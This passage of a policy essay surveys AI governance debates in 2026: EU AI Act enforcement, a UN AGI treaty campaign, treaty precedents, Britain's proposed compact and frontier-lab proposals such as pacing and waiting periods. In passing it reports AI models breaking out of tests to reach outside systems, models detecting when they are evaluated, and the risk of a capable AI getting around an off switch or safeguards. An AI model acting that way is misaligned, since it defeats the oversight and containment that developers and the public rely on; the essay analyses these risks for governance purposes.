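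Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

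The Commission may not have the legal power to go much further. The Act exempts research and testing that companies do before putting a model on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say this covers the tests in question. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on how the law treats a test that reached the real world by mistake. The Act follows the pattern of product-safety law, in which most duties begin when a product goes on sale. RAND's researchers warned that some dangers begin earlier, when a capability first exists inside a company.

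Enforcement also relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. An open letter that Uuk describes, from Pour Demain and other groups, urges the EU to build the capacity to check those reports, including the figures for computing power. Without that capacity, whether a model is above the threshold depends largely on its provider's own calculations.

### Whether the law came too early

Critics can argue that the EU fixed its categories too soon. The original proposal had no category for the models that now cause most concern, the training duty was too broad, and the exemption for testing may exclude the most alarming incidents so far from the Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly delayed this problem without fixing it.

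The cost of those rules is still uncertain. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That would be 12 to 20 per cent of annual sales for a small firm whose only product brings in €200,000 a year, but about 0.2 per cent at most for a product that brings in €20 million. The estimate is a forecast, because companies have not yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. They have already spent money preparing, some of it for a deadline that has since moved. The Omnibus describes the burden as heavier than expected but gives no figure.

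An effect on investment would be even harder to establish. Investors can react to a law years before it applies, so the delay does not rule out an effect. However, European AI companies were already raising far less money than American ones before the Commission proposed the Act, and its duties also cover American companies that sell in Europe. Today's gap in investment is therefore not evidence that the Act had an effect.

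Supporters of the early start can reply that already having a bill in progress let the EU deal with general-purpose models sooner. The Act took about 39 months from proposal to publication. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing a law, and every later stage had taken as long as it did, the duties for general-purpose models would have started in about March 2027 and enforcement in March 2028. The AI Office would have had no legal power to question anyone about the break-ins of 2026.

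That calculation probably exaggerates the benefit. The Omnibus took only eight months, so the EU can legislate quickly when its institutions agree. A short bill on general-purpose models alone might have passed much faster than the whole Act. But the Omnibus was quick partly because it amended an existing law. Lawmakers also used it to ban a kind of image generator that they had not thought to ban in 2024. The EU seems better able to correct early mistakes than the American Congress is, which weakens one of Winter and Bullock's main reasons for waiting.

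The Act does not clearly show that it is better to write rules late. The high-risk rules, which date from 2021, had to be postponed, while the chapter on models, which lawmakers added during the negotiations, started on time. But that chapter covers only a few dozen companies, one office enforces it, and the Commission could itself organise the writing of the Code. The high-risk rules cover many industries and depend on slow-moving standards bodies and authorities in 27 countries, so they might have been just as late if lawmakers had written them in 2024.

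The official reasons for the delay also concern lead times more than categories. More than three years after the Commission's request, the standards bodies had finished one standard. Passing the law later would have made the others less urgent but no quicker to write. The mistake was to set a start date before anyone knew how long the preparations would take. But missing standards do not explain every change. If lateness had been the only problem, lawmakers would not have needed to weaken the training duty.

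The causes may be easier to separate after December 2027. If the standards and national authorities are ready by then and companies still can't apply the high-risk categories sensibly, the 2021 design will be the more likely cause. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between postponing again and enforcing rules that companies have no agreed way to meet.

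## The campaign for a United Nations agreement on AGI

The European Union can order a dangerous AI model off its own market, but it can't stop a company or government elsewhere from building one. Jerome Glenn wants the United Nations to close that gap before AGI exists. Glenn runs the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington that has organised international studies of the future since 1996. Since 2023 the project has collected experts' views on AGI, asked a larger group to rate possible rules, and produced scenarios. Glenn has taken the results to the UN.

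### Questions for 55 experts

The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition* (2023) makes the campaign's case for an early start. It warns that AGI might arrive in less than ten years and that, without international rules and audits in place by then, a superintelligence that people did not want and could not control might follow. The Project counts a system as AGI only if it can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as people or better, so a system that outperformed every expert but could not edit its code would not qualify.

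A committee wrote 22 questions, including how countries could cooperate while racing each other, what powers a UN convention would need, and whether attempts to govern AGI might backfire. The Project then gathered the views of 55 experts and public figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. Some gave interviews or wrote replies. For others, the Project used statements it found online, so some of the famous people it included may never have seen the questions.

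The contributors disagreed even about how much time was left before AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was possible within a decade. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the missing ideas would take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI.

### Rating the rules

The Project next ran a Real-Time Delphi survey from 15 November to 31 December 2023. A traditional Delphi survey collects expert judgement in rounds, and organisers base each new questionnaire on the answers to the last one. In a Real-Time Delphi, a single questionnaire stays open online, and participants can return as often as they like to read other people's comments and edit their own.

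The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports on a questionnaire that covered 41 possible requirements and five models of global governance. The Project recruited participants through its national branches and other contacts, looking for politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AGI experts. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 gave at least one answer.

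One question was which features a UN agency should have if it certified national licences for non-military AGI. The table shows how many of those who answered gave each feature a 9 or a 10.

| Feature | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---:|
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| Compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| Ability to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI | 56% |
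| Clear distinction between rules for AGI and rules for narrower AI | 49% |
| National licensing procedures | 39% |
| Independent international system that continually monitors compliance | 38% |
| Software inside every AGI for continuous auditing | 29% |

The question assumed that there would be a UN agency and national licences. Respondents who opposed both could say so in a comment but not through their scores. The report recommends continuous auditing by built-in software, although fewer than a third of respondents gave it a top score.

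Participants agreed even less about how to organise global governance. The most popular model was a partnership of governments, businesses and other groups that would use narrow AI systems to carry out the rules. Of those who rated it, 51 per cent expected it to be highly or very highly effective. A UN agency that shared some work with existing bodies got 47 per cent. A decentralised AGI that nobody owned, nearly the opposite of a UN agency, got 45 per cent. Figures near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points even in a random sample of 229 people, and this sample was not random. The ratings therefore can't show which of these models people in the participants' professions would prefer.

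A Delphi study, like the human-factors researchers' joint paper, can show which questions experts think matter and what objections they have. One participant pointed out that an attacker might exploit an AGI's off switch. Others said that built-in auditing would do nothing about developers who ignored the law. These comments are useful to anyone drafting a treaty, regardless of who made them.

A rating can't prove that a measure would work. Seventy per cent of respondents strongly favoured an off switch, but engineers can't learn from that figure how to build one that a capable AI could not get around. Ratings of how effective a new institution would be are as hard to check as forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Respondents who read one another's comments can correct mistakes, but they can also move toward a popular view.

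### From a Delphi to the General Assembly

Glenn then chaired an expert panel for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly, and dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, likens it to Britain's House of Lords. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, among the members. In May 2025 the panel called for:

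- a special session of the General Assembly on AGI
- a global observatory to follow progress and give warnings
- a system for certifying safe AGI
- consideration of a UN convention and an agency for AGI

A special session would help set an agenda and an observatory would build capacity, but only a convention could create binding rules. The former presidents could advise the Assembly but not commit it to anything. NDTV's headline, *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, nevertheless attributed the warning to the UN itself.

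Glenn (2025) recounts in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* that the Council submitted the report to the Assembly's president, and that guests discussed it at a dinner for the next president, Annalena Baerbock. An open letter with 230 signatories also asked for a special session, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*. In November 2025, six months after the panel reported, Glenn was still calling for one in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

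In August 2026 the Millennium Project (2026) released *Future AI–AGI*, a 169-page study that adds five scenarios for how governance might develop by 2035. Its expert views come from the 2023 study, conducted when ChatGPT was less than a year old, though the press release calls it the most extensive overview yet of expert judgement on the subject. The web page for the study, *Future AI* (Millennium Project, 2026), also describes the Delphi as a survey of 335 people, about a hundred more than answered.

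### How long treaties take

Countries have to negotiate a treaty, ratify it under their own laws and set up a way to check compliance. If this takes longer than the time left before AGI, they must start before they know what AGI will be like. Two weapons treaties show roughly how long the process can take.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 1961, when the General Assembly calls for a treaty | 1980, when negotiators in Geneva form a working group |
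| Opens for signature | July 1968 | January 1993 |
| Comes into force | March 1970 | April 1997 |
| Time from start to force | About 8 years | About 17 years |
| Later checks | Stronger inspections from 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme | Inspectors confirm destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023 |

If talks on AGI began in 2027 and took as long as these, a treaty would come into force in about 2035 or 2044. Based on figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the chance that AGI will exist is roughly 14 per cent by 2035 and nearly 30 per cent by 2044. The AI Futures Project expects AGI much sooner, and if its forecast is right, either treaty would probably be too late.

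These cases support the claim that treaties are slow, but both treaties came long after the weapons they cover. The General Assembly called for the Non-Proliferation Treaty 16 years after Hiroshima, and armies had used poison gas on a large scale in 1915. Glenn argues that shared fear of nuclear war led to agreements and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. During the Cold War, however, people already knew that the bombs existed and what they could do.

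The Outer Space Treaty is a better precedent for acting first. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon before anyone had landed there. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June 1966, and the treaty was in force by October 1967. Negotiations could move quickly partly because the General Assembly had agreed on the main principles in 1963, and partly because the treaty set up no system for inspecting satellites.

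Much of the delay in the chemical weapons talks was political. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987, and more drafting could not have changed that. But negotiators had kept a shared draft since the mid-1980s, which they could finish when Soviet policy changed. Early talks can be worthwhile even when they have no immediate prospect of success.

Glenn proposes a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Countries took this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, scientists published evidence of the ozone hole over Antarctica, and by September 1987 governments had agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. The same approach has worked less well for climate change. The climate convention dates from 1992,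 but its first protocol with binding targets did not come into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

### Writing a treaty without a definition

Disagreement over what counts as AGI makes a treaty harder to write, because laws need definitions to establish who has which duties. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, calls AGI a "wicked problem", a planner's term for a problem with no settled formulation and no point at which it is solved. The proposed answer is to use adaptable rules and learn from them during the transition to AGI.

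However, Doker also lists irreversible solutions as a feature of wicked problems. Adaptable rules therefore suit only the parts of the problem where mistakes can be reversed, such as reporting requirements for companies.

Existing treaties offer more practical ways around the problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines a nuclear weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical intended for a banned purpose, and also lists specific chemicals. Its members can update those lists, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, which had been used in an attack in England the year before. An AI treaty could similarly ban certain outcomes, such as an AI that its operators cannot shut down, and keep an updatable list of abilities that require inspection. Its members would still need tests for those abilities.

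### Checking who complies

Some Delphi participants doubted that a UN agency could enforce anything, since the UN had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and landmines. One warned that developers could build AGI in secret. The Project recommends learning from the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, but the Biological Weapons Convention has none. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001.

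AI may be easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because the most advanced systems need a lot of hardware. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent. One supplier also dominates the design of AI chips, one their manufacture, and one the machines that print them. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use at a few sites.

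Knowing where chips are does not show what they are being used for, and developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Tests of the models can also mislead inspectors, because some models can detect when they are being tested. The Delphi's questions about licensing covered only non-military AGI, and a treaty with the same limit would leave out the military systems that rival governments would fear most.

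### The fear of losing the race

Many politicians believe that a country which regulates AI first will fall behind its rivals. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Even if countries are competing, Abiri argues, giving up safety rules makes sense only if three things are true: the extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation substantially, and the lead helps national security more than the missing safeguards harm it.

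Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that forgoes regulation to stay ahead would give up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Well-designed rules can help companies by making their duties clear. An unregulated race makes everyone less secure, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, then through biological weapons that are easier to build, and eventually through AGI that nobody can control.

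The argument about lasting leads is good but incomplete, because a rival that can close a gap in months can also overtake a country that pauses. Much of the research on rules and innovation concerns environmental regulation, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness, but a ban on training powerful models would be far more restrictive than a limit on exhaust fumes.

A simple game shows what follows if Abiri is right about leads. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for one of two similar countries.

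| This country's choice | Other country regulates | Other country races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regulate | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if a lead lasts | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if a lead soon disappears | 2 | 1 |

If a lead lasts, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both regulated. If a lead soon disappears, each does better by regulating as long as the other does too. Each then needs only a reliable assurance that the other will regulate, which a treaty with inspections could provide. Without that assurance, each may still race for fear that the other will. Abiri's point about leads therefore supports regulating together more than regulating alone. The case for acting alone depends on showing that the rules impose little burden, which is plausible for incident reports but much less plausible for a moratorium.

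The game also suggests that an agreement could begin with two countries. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, before the final negotiations. In *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society*, Di Berardo (2026) reports that Glenn has spoken of quiet moves toward an American-Chinese deal on AI. Such a deal would probably be quicker than a UN convention, but it would give little say to the 118 countries that, by the UN's count, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

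### The UN's own scientific panel

Governments have so far used the UN to gather evidence on AI and discuss it. They promised an independent scientific panel in September 2024 and established it in August 2025, and it published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Onmanorama (2026). Even though the panel has no binding powers, its first findings came 21 months after governments promised it. Its first full report is due in 2027.

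The panel's 40 members describe the evidence dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable". They suggest tests that change as AI improves, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. These would provide evidence sooner, but governments would still have to decide what to do in the meantime. The panel's mandate prevents it from recommending policies, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres was not bound by it and told governments at the launch "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported.

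The panel also found more than 40 types of governance measure already in use, but very little evidence of how well they work. Supporters of immediate rules therefore can't point to one with a proven record, but waiting for proof, as others prefer, won't produce it unless some government adopts a rule and measures the result.

The panel's report is less independent of earlier warnings than it may appear. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also led the International AI Safety Report, which the panel's report cites for the evidence dilemma, and contributed to Glenn's 2023 and 2025 work. These reports should therefore not count as separate confirmations of the finding, though his involvement does not make it wrong. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raise the broader concern that the panel has not shown how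 it secures its independence. The General Assembly also barred the panel from studying military AI, so it cannot assess an important part of the race.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for this "Manchester Compact". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

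Burnham argued that action was urgent because AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. The Compact's central principle, that people must always keep control of AI, avoids the question of what counts as AGI.

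Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes for agreement at the summit that November. A year is realistic for a statement of principles, because the G20 does not make treaties and its members would not have to ratify anything. For the same reason, a government could sign the Compact and then ignore it. The institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain has offered its expertise to other countries. These steps could give the principles some practical effect even if they remain voluntary.

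When asked about a domestic AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for comprehensive legislation in September, and the government's reply stressed the role of existing regulators. Waiting could spare companies from conflicting national rules and would reassure ministers who fear the race. But Britain would then have to wait for the slowest important member of the G20. A duty to report serious incidents would cost companies little, and California and New York passed theirs without an international agreement. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit, but his government has set no date for a bill.

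## Proposals from the leading AI companies in 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading company announced a pause. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies asked for government action, and one of these companies delayed a training run.

The companies had commercial reasons for their proposals as well as worries about safety, because they can plan around known rules more easily than improvised orders. In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the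 government had vetted.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the June events "a bit of a wake-up call". In July 2026 he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes that the United States set up a standards body to test the most capable models. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain and thinks it is probably only a few years away.

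Hassabis's model for the new body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would probably pay most of the body's costs, so that it could afford expert staff and enough computing power for large tests. Axios reports that Hassabis wants most of its board members to be independent.

The body would decide which models to cover by their scores on a set of benchmarks, and would update the benchmarks as AI improved. This would cover an efficient model that falls below the European Union's threshold for computing power, but only after its developer had trained it. The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write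 its own and keep them secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

This sequence is meant to answer the objection that too little is known to write good rules. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably identify a dangerous model, so a law passed today might require companies to pass the wrong ones. In the voluntary stage, the body could try its tests on real models and drop the poor tests before any company faced a penalty for failing them. Passing them would become mandatory once the tests were good enough, regardless of how far away AGI was. Winter and Bullock say only that governments should act when the need becomes clear.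 Hassabis offers a more definite condition, although someone would still have to decide when the tests were good enough.

The evidence for that decision may come slowly. If the body passed ten models and none caused serious harm, up to about 26 per cent of the models it passes could still be dangerous, by the same calculation as for the recombinant DNA experiments. The body could learn faster by asking researchers to train models with hidden flaws and checking whether its tests find them. Review would also be voluntary, so the developer that most needs it could refuse.

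The voluntary stage also had a precedent. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described an order that let companies give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. The order gave the government no power to block a release, but officials found such a power in export law the same month. Hassabis's main additions were a permanent body and a route from voluntary tests to compulsory ones.

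Start-ups and universities whose models are behind the frontier would be exempt. This protects small developers but could leave dangerous models uncovered. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models might have the hacking abilities of today's best systems and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. If the body kept raising its thresholds to match the best models, an open model with those abilities might no longer count as frontier. To cover such a model, the thresholds would need to depend on what it can do, not on how it ranks against other models.

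A review before release also comes too late to prevent harm inside the company, such as the break-ins that models carried out during tests in 2026. But Hassabis allows for stronger measures if the danger grows, including a slowdown that the body would coordinate among the leading developers.

### A letter asking for the means to slow down

OpenAI disclosed one of those break-ins on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading supporter of fast development, but he said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

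On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

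Unlike the 2023 letter, which called for a pause, this one called for the ability to arrange one. The value of that ability does not depend much on when AGI arrives. To slow down automated research, for example, officials might need to know how much computing power each company uses for it, and rival companies and countries would have to believe the figures. Nobody could arrange that in the week after an emergency. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that without groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

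OpenAI backed the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, saying the world might need to slow AI's advance "at some point in the future". A company can agree with that without slowing down, because OpenAI did not specify what would show that the point had come. Governments can still usefully act on the employees' request while companies disagree about when to slow down.

### The commitment signed at the White House

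On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, the document asks each company to:

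- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an external auditor assess the controls independently
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, and that the document allows for turning the steps into law over time. The commitment resembles the first stage of Hassabis's plan, but he named a condition for moving to the second.

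An auditor who checks whether a company's controls work as intended also can't necessarily tell whether those controls are sufficient. For example, the auditor could confirm that an alarm sounds when a model in a sealed test reaches the internet, but the model might reach an outside system by a route that nobody at the company had considered.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the recent hacking incidents were a reason to doubt self-policing, since the consequences would grow as models improved.

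A remark that day by Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supports the case for waiting. He said that advances in technology had helped make obsolete the proposals in a House report on AI from December 2024, less than two years earlier. Congress could easily abandon a report, but if it had turned the proposals into law, companies might now be following outdated rules.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

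Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than the commitment he had signed. Earlier in the year, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he called for a slowdown. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he followed this on 30 November with a second essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2".

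In that essay Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training, internal use or release. These powers would apply much earlier than Hassabis's review, so they could cover dangers that arise before release.

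Amodei also wants a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. He is not worried about companies using AI to write code that filters data, which they have done for years. But he thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor without any human understanding the process, and that no company should let it. A law would have to draw a line between these extremes. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend it.

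The waiting period is a binding rule that legislators could write while knowing fairly little about the danger. They would not have to predict how a new model might fail, because the delay would give evaluators time to find out. They would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities", and a company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements instead of one large one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures would gain. The figures below are medians with wide uncertainty, taken from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

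| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland thinks this is also useful as practice.

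Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

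The AI Futures Project estimates from its model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic continued its other research, so starting one training run later set it back much less than six weeks without any progress would have. The AI Futures Project had to revise its forecasts sharply the month before, so the exact number deserves little weight, but even three times the estimate would be only 6 to 9 days.

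Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he and Lifland are both right, Anthropic gave up a large part of any lead it had and gave the world a few more days. A company has little reason to accept such a delay again unless its rivals do too, which is an argument for a common rule.

But the estimate does not cover every purpose of the delay. Six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if it stops someone from stealing the new model. Six weeks may also be too short or longer than necessary, and outsiders could judge this better if Anthropic published the standard it has to meet before training begins.

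### Company thresholds as timing devices

A company safety threshold ties a precaution to what AI can do. The company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies along these lines. Because the promise doesn't depend on a date, a company can make it without forecasting when AGI will arrive.

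These policies began as rough drafts. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, expected early versions to lack good explanations and need frequent revision. It advised critics to watch how often companies revised their policies and whether they eventually resolved the open questions. It suggested that policymakers could encourage companies to keep improving their methods, as an alternative to imposing detailed rules or waiting.

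A threshold can still come too late. If safeguards take time to prepare, work on them has to start while the ability is some way below the dangerous level:

starting level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose danger begins at 100 on some scale, models' scores double every six months, and the safeguards take nine months to build. Work on the safeguards has to start when the score reaches about 35. If progress speeds up and scores double every three months, it has to start at 12.5. A company that waits for a score of 100 before starting will be nine months late in both cases, but in the second case the score will have reached 800 by the time the safeguards are ready.

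Anthropic meets its threshold for AI-accelerated progress if it either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR had published its estimate of the company's acceleration five days earlier.

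Acting on an expectation provides the lead time that the formula requires. That lead time is especially valuable when the danger is faster research, because the acceleration shortens the time left to prepare. Acting on an expectation also offers a way out of the evidence dilemma.

Outsiders can't check a company's expectations the way they can check a test result. A company can forecast slower progress to avoid expensive safeguards, or faster progress to impress investors. Anthropic made its statement in a document for investors, who might see rapid acceleration as good news, although the law punishes companies that mislead them. If the expected progress doesn't happen, the company will have paid for safeguards early, and after several false alarms its staff may stop taking the threshold seriously.

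Companies could reduce these risks by publishing the forecast behind such a decision, with dates and probabilities, and asking an outside evaluator for a separate forecast. If a forecast date passed without the expected progress, they could relax the safeguards. Readers could also see which companies usually predict progress too early or too late.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. There are good reasons to look for it in these proposals. Compulsory tests and resident evaluators would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. Under Hassabis's plan, the leading companies would pay for the body that tests them and help write its first tests. In most industries, an agreement between rivals to slow production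 would look like a cartel.

Both proposals include some protection against this. Hassabis exempts models behind the frontier. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and says complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz quotes both points and strongly agrees with them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). An industry looking for protection would more often ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability.

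The voluntary commitment that Trump signed relies on auditors whom the companies choose and pay. In that respect, it is also more open to capture than Amodei's plan, which would use government agencies or evaluators that those agencies license.

Sacks's charge is therefore a better reason to improve the proposals than to reject them. Congress could set the companies' fees by law, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its money after a bad result. It could also leave any decision about an industry-wide slowdown to public officials.

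### The charge of hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, links predicted dates for AGI to funding and competition. It also argues that talk of imminent AGI supports the companies' power. People can't check a promise about a transformed future today, but it can attract money and make the firms that build AGI look like the natural choice to manage it.

The 2026 proposals give this argument some support. Hassabis predicts AGI's impact may be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast. He told Axios that companies would value the "frontier" label for its prestige, so the body that tests the companies would also advertise them.

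However, a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. METR is an outside evaluator, and Todd found that experts had mostly underestimated AI's recent progress. The break-ins during tests happened regardless of what anyone had forecast. Hassabis himself writes that technologists should not settle the economic and moral questions about AGI alone.

Incident reports, better security and outside testing would be worthwhile even if AGI were decades away, but a waiting period for AI that improves AI makes much less sense if research is unlikely to accelerate. The hype argument is therefore a stronger objection to measures that depend on the companies' own forecasts, and a good reason to have someone else check those forecasts.

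### The call for prohibition

Some critics think governments should go much further than the companies suggest. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban now and argues against waiting for another warning shot.

There is a serious case for an early ban on superintelligence. If a single failure could be irreversible, governments can't rely on learning from it and improving the rules afterwards. They could pass a ban before reliable safety tests exist, because the lack of tests would itself be a reason to stop. By Collingridge's reasoning, a ban would also be easier to pass before anyone depends on a superintelligence, although he would have asked how a government could correct a mistaken ban.

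Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and AI offers great benefits. He also believes developers can make AI safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small.

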